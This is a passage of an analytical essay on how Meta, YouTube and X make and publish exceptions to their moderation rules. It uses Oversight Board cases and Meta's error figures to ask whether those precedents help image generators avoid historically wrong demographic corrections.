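These overrides are extremely rare, though less rare than the table suggests. Meta calls an allowance "scaled" when it covers something like a phrase, and one scaled allowance can keep many posts up. If each of the six scaled allowances in the last year had protected 10,000 posts, there would have been one protected post for every 4,600 removals. Meta doesn't publish how many posts the allowances cover, or how many allowances it considered and refused.

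The counts also show a shift toward politicians that no one would expect from the written test. Allowances for people other than politicians fell from 60 in the year to June 2023 to 18 the next year and 24 the year after, while those for politicians rose from 9 to 20. Elections may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that the policy team is more likely to notice a politician's post, as it did the prime minister's in 2016.

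So few allowances cannot fix ordinary errors. In a statement reprinted by TipRanks, the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its decisions, said that the company was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. At 99% accuracy, that would mean a million mistakes daily. Marketplace's *Can 15,000 moderate the content of 2 billion?* (2020) reported that about 15,000 people, most of them contractors, reviewed content for Facebook and Instagram. The newsworthiness allowance is for posts that break a rule, so when a reviewer misreads a harmless post as a threat, the remedy is a better second review.

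### The "spirit of the policy"

Meta's second override covers posts that break the wording of a rule but not its purpose. The public learned how it worked mainly from the Oversight Board's decision *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023). During Sri Lanka's financial crisis, a Facebook post asked for donations of medicines. Meta's rules on restricted goods prohibited this, but presumably weren't meant to stop people from supplying hospitals that had run short. Meta left the post up and, for a set period, allowed other posts seeking medicines for Sri Lanka.

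Meta makes an exception when a policy's rationale and the company's values call for a different result from a strict reading. This test is itself a standard, added on top of the rules that had replaced standards. Only Meta can invoke it. Users couldn't learn about it from the Community Standards, the company's public rules, and people who reported a post didn't learn that Meta had found a violation and excused it.

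The Oversight Board agreed that the post should stay but found that "secret, discretionary policy exemptions" were incompatible with Meta's human rights responsibilities. It also found no clear criteria for when an allowance begins or ends. Without such criteria, a request for medicines in another country's crisis might be decided differently for no good reason.

The Oversight Board asked Meta, among other things, to notify users who had reported an excused post and to publish the number of allowances, with the regions and languages affected. Meta's response to the decision, *Donation of Pharmaceutical Drugs to Sri Lanka*, committed the company to explaining the allowance in its Community Standards, which it expected to do by the end of the year. Meta evidently didn't finish, since the Board again urged it to complete the public explanation in a later case about child marriage. The Board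 also said in that case that Meta should use the allowance rarely because users can't foresee how it will apply. Meta is not known to have published a count of these allowances, so outsiders can't tell whether they are rarer than the newsworthy ones.

### YouTube's exceptions for context

YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic (EDSA) material. Uploaders have more influence over these decisions than at Meta, because YouTube publishes what its reviewers look for. Reviewers first check whether a video breaks a rule and, if it does, whether it contains enough context to justify leaving it up.

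Context can be basic facts about what the video shows, criticism of the views in it, or a warning not to imitate it. Security footage of a violent robbery is more likely to stay up if the video explains when, where and how the crime happened, and less likely if it has laughing emoji on top. The context has to be where viewers will find it, so a pinned comment may not count. For the most dangerous subjects, including hate speech and graphic violence, the context must be in the video's images or audio. YouTube's 2020 post *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* gives the example of a Second World War documentary with speeches by Nazi leaders, which may stay up if it provides historical context and doesn't aim to support them.

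Some material, such as footage of a deadly attack filmed by the attacker, can't qualify in any context. A video that does qualify may carry a warning or an age restriction. YouTube doesn't publish a count of exceptions, but a spokesperson said they apply to only a small portion of videos, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site.

The published test favors people who know how to use it. In 2007, YouTube removed a video of police brutally beating an Egyptian protester, then restored it and wrote a new exception to its rule on violence. Nicole Wong, then a lawyer at Google, told Klonick that the video had no title and she had no way of knowing what it was. A video posted without such context is still unlikely to get an exception unless a reviewer recognizes its importance without help.

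### The loosening at YouTube

YouTube also makes exceptions for the public interest, and in December 2024 it widened them without telling the public. The New York Times saw the training material for reviewers and reported the change in June 2025. Previously, reviewers removed a public-interest video if a quarter of it broke the rules. The new limit was half. For a three-hour podcast, the limit rose from 45 minutes of violating material to 90.

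Under the new training material, reviewers were also supposed to avoid restricting a video when its value as free expression might outweigh the risk of harm, and to take doubtful cases to a superior rather than remove the video. Public interest covered discussion of elections, race, gender, immigration and many other subjects.

The examples in the training material suggest that this second change mattered at least as much as the new limit. In a 43-minute video about hearings for Trump's cabinet appointees, YouTube found a single violation, a slur about a transgender person. In a South Korean video of more than three hours, a commentator imagined the country's former president in a guillotine. Both violations were short enough to pass easily under the old limit of a quarter of the video. YouTube kept the Korean video up partly because it judged that an execution by guillotine was "not feasible".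 Reviewers also kept up a video that falsely claimed Covid vaccines alter people's genes, because it covered recent news and didn't explicitly advise against vaccination.

A YouTube spokesperson, Nicole Bell, told the Times that the company updates its guidance as the definition of public interest evolves. Ahmed thought profit was driving the wider trend among platforms, since looser moderation costs less and keeps more material online. In the first three months of 2025, YouTube removed 192,586 videos as hateful or abusive, 22% more than a year earlier. So such removals didn't fall under the looser exceptions, though the total doesn't show how many videos the exceptions kept online.

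A year after the change, YouTube updated its public rules to partly reflect it. Naidu (2025), in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*, reports that on December 4, 2025, YouTube added public-interest material to the exceptions in several of its policies. The current version mentions legislative proceedings, campaign speeches and comments at a public hearing that dispute official health advice. It gives no limit on how much of a video may break the rules, so a creator who reads it still won't learn about the half-video threshold.

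### Twitter's public-interest notice

When Twitter introduced its notice in 2019, it acknowledged that it had left up some rule-breaking posts in the public interest and that "it wasn't clear when and how" it had made those decisions. Under the new system, such a post could stay up, but viewers had to click through a screen to see it.

The company, now called X, still has this exception in 2026. It applies only to high-profile accounts of current officeholders, candidates, nominees and registered political parties. X's enforcement team passes eligible posts to the Trust and Safety team, which makes a recommendation to its senior leaders, who decide. In 2019, Twitter's legal, public policy and regional staff also took part in the decision.

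X weighs the severity of likely harm against the value of letting people see what an official said. It will probably leave up an insult aimed at another politician in a policy debate, but remove a call to action that could harm a particular group. It doesn't expect to make any exceptions for terrorism. The notice states that the post broke a rule and gives context about the violation. X also limits likes, reposts and sharing, and stops its algorithm from recommending the post, so an official who gets the exception still loses reach.

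X writes that every decision "sets a new precedent" and that its decisions will build a case history that makes later ones easier. But it publishes neither that history nor a count of its decisions. Outsiders can see from the notice on a post that X overrode its rules, but they can't compare its reasons for keeping that post up with its reasons for removing another.

### Cross-check

Meta's cross-check program also began as a way to prevent over-enforcement, or removing too much, according to the company's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). Posts from selected accounts got a second review before Meta acted on them. Meta makes so many decisions each day that a second look at some of them is sensible, and wrongly removing a prominent account's post can affect many readers.

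The problem was that Meta selected accounts rather than posts, and didn't explain the choice to everyone else. In September 2021, Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal described the program using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program* notes that outsiders already knew the program existed, but not its scale. It covered millions of accounts. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* adds that it allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down.

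Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes Horwitz's account of Meta's confidential internal review in 2019, which found the favoritism widespread and "not publicly defensible". The reviewers wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." They also noted that people on the company's lists, unlike other users, could break the rules without any consequences.

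The Oversight Board thought Meta had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check when the Board considered Trump's suspension from Facebook. After the Journal's article, Meta asked the Board for advice, and the Board spent over a year examining how the company treats its most powerful users. In December 2022, the Board published its opinion, in which it criticized Meta for putting business concerns ahead of its human rights commitments. Meta responded with changes that it said would make the system more accountable and equitable, but kept the extra review. In April 2024, Meta renamed one part of the program.

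### Open exceptions and hidden ones

The 2016 photograph had the same value whether a prime minister or a stranger posted it. An exception for the photograph protects everyone who shares it, and Meta says the photograph is now visible across its platforms. Under cross-check, whether a post got a second review depended on the account, so a celebrity's post could stay up while an identical post by someone else was removed. Klonick had argued in 2018 that special rules for public figures and newsworthy events threatened users' fair opportunity to take part.

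Making an exception formally open to everyone doesn't by itself give everyone equal access. Anyone's post can qualify as newsworthy at Meta, but politicians received 45% of the allowances in the latest year. YouTube comes closer to equal access because it publishes its criteria, so uploaders can learn in advance what might keep a video from being removed. X openly treats users unequally, but readers can at least find out who is eligible for an exception and what those users give up in return.

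Publishing exceptions lets outsiders catch problems like these. Without Meta's annual counts, nobody outside the company could have noticed the politicians' growing share. Meta published no such figures for cross-check, and the public learned the findings of the 2019 review only through a leak two years later. Published reasons also help users, since someone whose post is taken down can point to a similar one that stayed up.

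The best argument for secrecy is that people exploit exact limits. Keydar and colleagues note that clear boundaries let people "walk the line", and a creator who knows that half a video is allowed to break the rules can fill 49% of it with abuse. That's a fair reason to keep a numerical threshold private, but not to hide that an exception exists, who can get it or how often the company grants it.

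A public count also shows when a company keeps making the same exception. In the Sri Lanka case, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta consider writing a standalone exception into the policy if it regularly uses an allowance for the same purpose. The next post asking for medicine would then be within the rules, whether or not anyone at Meta noticed it.

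## Moderation rules rewritten after they removed too much

A rule revision applies to every similar post that follows, so it can affect many more posts than the few dozen newsworthiness overrides Meta grants each year. After a 2022 case from India, the Oversight Board recommended an exception to Meta's rules on sexual exploitation for some posts that show an assault to raise awareness of such abuse. According to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), more than 15,000 posts met the new criteria in three months. Meta would have removed some of them under the old rule, though the Board doesn't say how many.

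### What the Oversight Board can require

Users can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. A panel of five members prepares each decision, and a majority of the whole Board must agree to it. Meta must follow the Board's decision to restore or remove the post. The company has also committed to act on "identical content with parallel context", so a ruling on one picture can protect other copies posted for the same purpose.

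The Board usually adds nonbinding recommendations about Meta's rules or systems. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days, but it can refuse them. The same applies to a policy advisory opinion, which Meta requests when it has a question about a general rule instead of a particular post. The Board can order Meta to restore a photograph, but it can only advise Meta to change the rule under which the photograph was removed.

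In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. It also made 48 recommendations. By August 2025 its total had reached 317, and Meta had published enough information to show that it had fully carried out 60 and partly carried out 47. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a more favorable summary, in which the company had committed to implementing "or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Exploring feasibility can end in a refusal, and by the Board's count it had done so for 12 recommendations.

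### A breast-cancer post and a nudity filter

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram for "Pink October", a breast-cancer awareness campaign. It combined eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A machine-learning classifier trained to find nudity removed the post. The company's written rule banned uncovered female nipples but made an exception for "breast cancer awareness". The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* explains that the classifier failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the picture in Portuguese.

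The user appealed to the company, then still called Facebook, and afterward to the Board. Once the Board took the case, Facebook restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide because everyone now agreed. The Board replied that the two sides only had to disagree when the user ran out of internal appeals. Otherwise, the company could avoid a ruling by correcting whichever posts the Board selected. Facebook didn't restore the post until December, so the post missed most of the campaign it was made for.

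Facebook also considered it irrelevant whether software or a person had removed the post. The Board thought it mattered a great deal, writing that when software makes the whole decision, the policies are "essentially embedded into code". The written rule included the exception, but the classifier didn't apply it to this post.

In January 2021 the Board overturned the removal. It recommended that the company get better at detecting text on pictures, tell users when software had removed their posts, and let them appeal to a person. It also recommended continuously auditing a representative sample of automated removals.

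The company changed its detection that July in response to a case about a single post. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) describes an improved method for finding references to breast cancer in the text of Instagram posts. Between February 25 and March 27, 2023, the method helped send human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts, about 80 a day, that Meta's systems would previously have removed.

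The 2,500 figure counts posts that people reviewed. Meta doesn't report how many of those the reviewers kept up, or how many awareness posts the filter still removes. The figure shows that the change affected many posts besides the original one, but it doesn't measure how accurate the filter has become.

### The blanket rule on "shaheed"

The nudity rule didn't need rewriting because its written exception already covered the Brazilian post, but the rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" was itself flawed.

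"Shaheed" is often translated as "martyr". Meta keeps a confidential list of dangerous organizations and people, including terrorists and drug traffickers, and it used to remove any post that called someone on the list "shaheed". It presumed that the word always expressed praise, and it did not apply its usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta believed the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

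The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) gives examples of posts that Meta would have removed under this rule:

- a resident's complaint about the state of a road named after a listed person, if the name included "shaheed"
- a government's press release confirming a listed person's death
- a human rights defender's account of the state executing a listed person without trial

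Speakers of Arabic and many other languages also use "shaheed" for people who die in accidents, in disasters or while serving their country. It can be a first name or a surname. New Zealand's government had used the plural for the victims of the Christchurch terrorist shooting. Yet when Meta translated its policy from English into Arabic, it simply used "shaheed" for "martyr" in an example about calling a terrorist a martyr.

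The Board found that the presumption caused two kinds of unnecessary removal. It required Meta to remove neutral posts about listed people. It also discouraged reviewers from considering context, which made them more likely to remove posts about people who weren't on the list. For example, reviewers might remove a post in which a family called a relative "shaheed" and also named and condemned the listed terrorists who had killed him.

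Meta had been reconsidering the rule since 2020 without reaching agreement. In February 2023 it asked the Board to consider three options. Meta could keep the ban. It could remove the word by default, allowing it only if a reviewer first established that the post was, say, news reporting, and then found no sign of violence. Or it could allow the word by default, removing the post only if it showed a sign of violence or broke another rule. Meta said that establishing a permitted context first would take much more human review and cause substantially more errors.

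The Board chose a version of the last option and narrowed the list of signs, which Meta had borrowed from its guidance on violent threats.

| Sign of violence that Meta proposed | What the Board recommended |
|---|---|
| A picture of a weapon | Keep |
| A stated intention to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so | Keep |
| A reference to a known violent incident | Limit to events on Meta's own list, such as terrorist attacks |
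| Military language | Drop as too broad |
| A reference to arson, looting or other destruction | Drop as too broad |
| A call for violence against people | Drop, because another rule already bans it |

It also restored the exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation, even for posts with one of these signs. News outlets often illustrate reports of a militant's death with a picture of him holding a weapon, which doesn't make the reports praise.

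A minority of the Board disagreed. Some members wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers, which can attract recruits. Others pointed out that nobody had good data on the harm or the number of mistaken removals, and preferred to err on the side of safety. The majority answered that no research had shown the word to cause violence, and that Meta's other rules would still prohibit open glorification.

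The Board delayed its opinion after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, to check whether it still held. It commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts using "shaheed", and only two of them supported Hamas. The researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up, which weakens this evidence because Meta was especially likely to have removed posts praising Hamas.

After the opinion came out in March 2024, Meta tested the shorter list on real posts from the countries where the question arose most, and on July 2 it agreed to adopt the new rule in full. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), the test suggested that the Board's three signs would catch the most potentially harmful posts without restricting too much speech. The company refused to publish the number of names on its list or its accuracy in each language.

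The Board's data team later found that the daily number of posts containing "shaheed" and with more than 50,000 views was 19.5% higher in October 2024–April 2025, after the change, than in March–August 2024, before it. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) repeats the figure as evidence of the policy's effect.

One would expect the word to appear more often after Meta lifted a ban, but the comparison has no control group, and news of deaths in the region could also have increased its use. The count also doesn't separate mourning from glorification. To test the minority's fear, Meta would have to report how many harmful posts the new rule lets through.

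### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta loosened enforcement much more broadly, under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". Its automated systems would keep searching for illegal posts and the most serious violations. For less serious violations, Meta would rely more on user reports before acting.

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be wrong, excluding its work against large spam attacks. To reduce these mistakes, Meta turned off the automated systems that made too many, gave others more information, and required more confidence before removing a post, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

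The last remedy involves a trade-off. A classifier gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule, and Meta removes posts that score above a threshold. If Meta raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, it stops removing harmless posts that scored 0.90, but it also stops removing the harmful ones.

Meta has since published figures on both sides of that trade-off. The last column of the table gives the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, meaning its estimated share of all views.

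| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes cut by half | About 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes cut by more than 75% | Higher, no figure given |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About the same, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
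| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

The early American figures count mistakes, so they don't show whether Meta's moderation became more accurate. A company that removes half as many posts at the same accuracy also makes half as many mistakes. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and those for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

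The worldwide figures, which Meta first published in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), are more useful because they measure precision, the share of removals that were correct. Instagram's precision rose from just over 87% to about 92% by mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The number of mistakes is still very large. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives at least 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day in total.

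Precision doesn't measure the harmful posts that Meta misses, so it has to be read alongside prevalence, the share of views that go to harmful content. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content was about three times as high in mid-2026 as in late 2024. Meta's explanation for the increase has changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase to the changes it made to reduce mistakes. In the next report, Meta attributed most of the rise to new training for the people who label its samples, and in 2026 it cited "real world events". So the change in enforcement caused some of the increase, but not necessarily most of it.

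Prevalence in most other categories stayed fairly steady. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, after Meta began using large language models to find posts it had been missing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that newer AI systems caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Unlike a higher threshold, a better detector can reduce both missed violations and wrongful removals.

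### Did harm rise?

Critics began to report harm within months. In June 2025 three advocacy groups published a survey of 7,000 people who use Meta's platforms, most of whom said they felt less safe, according to 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy*. The respondents were mainly women and LGBTQ people, so the survey is useful for learning about people the old rules were meant to protect, but it can't represent all users. It also measured how safe people felt rather than the number of abusive posts.

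The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tried to supply such a count in June 2026. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party, and posted in the six months before and after the change. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports their main finding, that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000.

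However, the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, as Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports. Dividing by those totals gives a different picture:

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
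| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate rose by roughly two-thirds as a share of comments, while the share of bullying didn't change. The lawmakers received four times as many threats as before, but part of that increase probably came from Meta's separate decision to stop limiting political posts in people's feeds, which brought more commenters to politicians' pages. CCDH's count is also approximate, because the language models that sorted the comments were right only about 79% of the time.

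Meta questioned the conclusions and said its own data showed the prevalence of hate speech holding steady through 2025. Meta had loosened its hate speech rules in the same period, which weakens this defense because remarks it now permits no longer count as violations.

The better evidence against Meta is the drop in automated removals. Ynetnews reports that they fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. Fixing mistakes would explain the whole drop only if about half of the earlier removals had been wrong, and Meta estimated that 10% to 20% were. The looser rules may explain some of the rest. But unless people were posting much less abuse, Meta also stopped removing millions of posts that its systems had correctly identified as violations.

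### Single posts or error rates

In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar evelyn douek (2021) argues that moderation on this scale will always involve error. Douek thinks regulators should therefore ask which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error a platform should prefer, including how many wrongful removals to accept in exchange for less abuse. A company might, for instance, tolerate more wrongful removals to stop images of child abuse than to keep nudity out of people's feeds.

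A year later, Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, criticized treating moderation as a kind of court, where officials apply rules to one post after another and users appeal. By the time a post reaches an appeal, the company has already made the important decisions, such as what to automate and how to design the review process. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Douek wants regulators to learn from administrative law, which governs how public agencies work, instead of judicial procedure.

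The Board issued 65 decisions in 2024. Even if each had led Meta to correct 10,000 other posts, the total would have been 650,000, only slightly more than the number of mistakes Meta was making every day in late 2025.

The Board's best reply is that it uses single posts to find faults in the system. One picture from Brazil exposed a classifier that missed Portuguese text, and the Board asked for audits of automated removals, much as Douek would. In its "shaheed" opinion, which wasn't about any one post, the Board accepted that moderation at scale sometimes means tolerating errors, and it asked Meta for its classifiers' precision and recall (the share of all violations that they catch) in different languages. Some recommendations have also affected very large numbers of people. One led Meta to let users avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short lesson on the rule, and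 Meta removed more than two million penalties this way in the first half of 2025.

Cases can also reveal a bad rule, which neither error rates nor Facebook's old quality check can do, because Meta measures precision against its own rules. When Meta removed a complaint about a road because the road's name included "shaheed", it applied the rule correctly, so an audit would have counted the removal as a success. To find the fault, somebody had to read the posts and ask whether removing them served the rule's purpose.

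Douek's criticism still applies to the Board's powers, because Meta must follow the Board's decisions about posts but not its requests for error rates. In January 2021 the Board asked for the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers reversed. Meta first published worldwide precision figures in December 2025, one for Facebook and one for Instagram. It has declined to publish accuracy by language, so Arabic speakers can't find out whether Meta wrongly removes their posts more often than posts in English.

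## Do the moderation precedents carry over to image generators?

The case for learning from content platforms has four premises:

1. The failures of 2024 came from a general rule that companies applied beyond its purpose.
2. Content platforms had the same kind of failure.
3. Published overrides and rule revisions reduced it there.
4. Whatever made those remedies work exists in image generators too, or companies can build it.

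If all four are true, the moderation precedents show how to avoid over-correction.

No author is known to have made this argument about demographic correction. The nearest comparison is *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (2025), by Carozza and Nossel, two members of Meta's Oversight Board. They want users of language models to be able to object to false or hateful content, get a reply, and reach a human in cases of severe harm. They call the models' content policies "paper-thin". Meta AI's use policy is just over three pages long, while the rules for Meta's social networks fill about 80. Carozza and Nossel don't discuss Gemini's pictures, and they are recommending their own board's approach.

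### Rules that reached past their purpose

The first premise holds for the soldiers, popes and Founding Fathers, since Raghavan admitted that Google's tuning had not allowed for such cases. The best objection draws on an essay by Noah Smith, who believes Google meant to recast history. If so, the rule was working as intended, and an exception for history would have defeated its purpose. Google's apology can't refute this, because the company wrote it after the uproar. A better reply is that Adobe's and Meta's generators made the same mistakes, and it is more likely that all three companies scoped a rule badly than that all three meant to recast history.

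An exception to a diversity rule would not have fixed some of the problems people complained about in 2024, such as when Gemini refused to draw a white family or Meta's tool couldn't draw an Asian man with a white wife. The argument from moderation therefore applies only to pictures that were factually wrong or didn't follow the user's words.

The second premise rests on cases like the napalm photograph from Vietnam. Facebook applied its rule because the picture showed a naked child, without considering the picture's place in history. Gemini's correction seems to have worked similarly, since it was triggered by a person of unstated race regardless of the year 1943. The Oversight Board (2024) describes the general problem in a paper on Meta's automated systems, which apply rules incorrectly because they handle context poorly.

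Someone could object that the two errors are opposites, since Facebook suppressed a true picture that a user chose to post, while Gemini made a false one that nobody requested. Carozza and Nossel similarly distinguish disputes over what users may post from disputes over what a company's model gives them. American law generally shields platforms from liability for users' posts, but Carozza and Nossel report that most legal experts expect no such shield for language models.

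The second premise still holds, because it requires only that the rules failed in the same way. The generator's task is easier in one respect, because the request for a German soldier includes the nationality and the date, whereas a Facebook reviewer had to recognize a photograph from 1972.

### What the published remedies achieved

Meta's revised rules and detectors spared some posts. After the breast-cancer case, for example, a better detector sent about 80 more posts a day to human reviewers instead of removing them. But in late 2025 Meta was making about 570,000 mistaken removals a day, roughly 7,000 times as many. The figures come from different years, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

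The third premise is weak for overrides, since Meta granted only 44 newsworthiness allowances in its latest reported year. Meta's largest reported reduction in mistakes came instead from loosening enforcement in 2025, which also let more harmful material through. An image company could likewise correct fewer requests, but the doctors in its images would then be less demographically varied.

Published cases did more to reveal bad rules, such as the one on "shaheed", than to reduce total errors. So the third premise should be only that some published revisions reduced particular kinds of wrongful removal, by amounts that are mostly unknown.

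### Restoring a post and redrawing a picture

The fourth premise is the hardest to apply to image generators, because a moderator judges something that already exists. If Facebook removes a photograph by mistake, it can put the photograph back, but an image generator has no original to restore. When it sets aside its diversity rule, it produces whatever the model would have drawn without the rule.

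That fallback is usually right about race for a German soldier, but for a general of the Haitian Revolution it may be a white man. On the DoFaiR benchmark, DALL·E 3 made many errors about who took part in historical events, even with no diversity instruction. An exception for history therefore has to tell the system to find out who was there and draw those people, in addition to switching off the correction.

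Moderation decisions also give only partial guidance on an open request, because they can help a company decide when to apply a correction but not what proportions to aim for. The Board had to decide whether posts with "shaheed" should stay up, and under what conditions. A company deciding how its image generator should depict doctors has to choose demographic proportions, and decisions about removing or restoring posts don't provide them.

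Another difference is that Meta can apply one decision to every later copy of a picture, because its Media Matching Service banks store fingerprints of pictures it has already judged. Requests to a generator vary in their wording, and even identical requests produce different pictures. To apply an earlier decision, the system must recognize that "a Wehrmacht private at Kursk" raises the same question as "a German soldier in 1943". This can fail, as it did in Google's image search, where results that looked right for "CEO" were still skewed for "CEO United States".

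### The missing complaints

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024. People whose posts are removed usually know it and have a reason to care. But the only person who sees an image generator's mistake may be a pupil who asked for a picture of the Founding Fathers because she didn't know what they looked like, so she has no reason to complain.

Those who do complain may get little help. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) examined Reddit discussions of generative AI tools and found that users were often frustrated by moderation failures and poor support afterward. Satisfied users have less reason to post on Reddit, so the study can't show how common these problems are, but it suggests that companies hadn't built anything like Meta's appeals process.

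Complaints would also overrepresent one kind of error. A user who asks for a soldier from 1943 and gets a Black woman can see the mistake at once, but a single image of a white male doctor looks plausible. A company that revised its rule only in response to complaints would keep adding exceptions to the correction and would rarely hear that it needed more variety. It would also need to audit open prompts regularly to find where variety was lacking.

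A defender of the fourth premise can reply that users of a generator can ask again. A second request takes seconds, whereas the breast-cancer post stayed down until most of the campaign was over. If many users respond to a picture of a medieval king with "no, historically accurate", the company has evidence of a problem without any formal appeal. But it would have to analyze users' conversations to find that evidence, which raises privacy concerns.

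Asking again works only if the system obeys the new words, which Gemini didn't do when users asked for historically accurate kings and popes.

### Exceptions in seconds

At X, senior leaders decide whether to leave up an official's rule-breaking post. Image generators were producing over 34 million pictures a day in December 2023. If only one in 10,000 had needed a person's judgment, people would have had to make over 3,400 decisions a day.

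The Board may be too slow for AI. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, told Rest of World (reprinted by The Living Library) that the "volume, velocity, and cross-language nature" of the problems the Board oversees had exploded. She questioned whether it could set precedents that change products. Image generators also behave differently across languages, and the *BAFIS* audit found a stronger skew toward white faces for German prompts than for English ones.

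However, a language model can read written exceptions while it handles a request, so no committee has to meet. Several of the systems that failed probably already had a language model between the user and the image model. The best support for the fourth premise is the DoFaiR tests that used looked-up facts and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o's image generator.

These tests don't show that a model will apply a vague exception as its writers intended. In 2023 ChatGPT had instructions to make choices "grounded in reality", and nobody knows how often it interpreted that phrase as covering history. A model's decision also sets no precedent that others can use if users can't identify the exception behind it, a difficulty that Keydar, Mor and colleagues raised about hate speech.

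Image companies have one advantage over social networks because they can easily rerun old cases. Willison quotes advice that the secret behind good system prompts is "test-driven development", which means writing tests first and then looking for instructions that pass them. A company could turn every confirmed mistake into a test prompt and run the whole collection before each release. The collection would include "A German soldier in 1943", along with "a doctor" and "a firefighter" to check that the fix for soldiers didn't remove variety elsewhere.

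AI developers can also act quickly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in June 2025 the company began rolling back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Meta, by contrast, started reconsidering its "shaheed" rule in 2020 and agreed to a new one in 2024. AI developers aren't always fast, though. Google took six months to bring back Gemini's pictures of people.

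So the fourth premise is partly true. Companies can write exceptions, add fact lookup and keep a file of past mistakes. But complaints can't do for generators what appeals do for platforms, and the precedents provide no target demographic distribution.

### Two prompts under five regimes

The prompts "a German soldier in 1943" and "a doctor" show where the moderation remedies help.

A fixed correction treats the two prompts alike because neither specifies a race. If ChatGPT had picked evenly from the six labels in its November 2023 instructions, two-thirds of the soldiers would not have been white. The same rule would have produced doctors of various races, as the company wanted, though critics could still dispute the proportions.

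With a context-conditioned default, the system uses the country and year in a prompt for soldiers to draw men who look like those who served. The prompt "a doctor" has no comparable details, so the system varies the people.

A user-adjustable default lets somebody who wants Korean doctors for a hospital brochure set that preference once. But a saved preference can itself become a fixed correction. Suppose a teacher sets the generator to draw half women and a wide range of skin tones, then asks for the German soldier a month later. Unless the context of her request overrides the setting, the generator will repeat the error that embarrassed Google.

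Overriding the correction after a complaint gives a better picture of a soldier only to the user who complained. Other users, including later ones, still get the wrong picture. Such overrides hardly affect pictures of doctors, because a single picture of a doctor rarely gives anyone grounds to complain.

Revising the rule extends the fix to later users. A company might add, for instance, "If the request concerns a real group or event, draw the people who took part." Each such exception moves the rule from a fixed correction toward a default that depends on context. If the company words the exception narrowly, generic requests for a doctor still produce varied people. If it turned off variety for every prompt that mentions a country, "a German doctor" would go back to the model's usual skew.

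| Regime | "A German soldier in 1943" | "A doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed correction | Usually wrong | Varied, in the company's proportions |
| Context-conditioned default | Right if the system recognizes the context | Varied if the system doesn't invent a context |
| User-adjustable default | Depends on the setting and on whether context outranks it | The user's choice, or else the company's default |
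| Override after complaint | Wrong at first, then right for the user who complained | Almost never changes |
| Revised rule | Right for later requests that the exception covers | Still varied if the exception is narrow |

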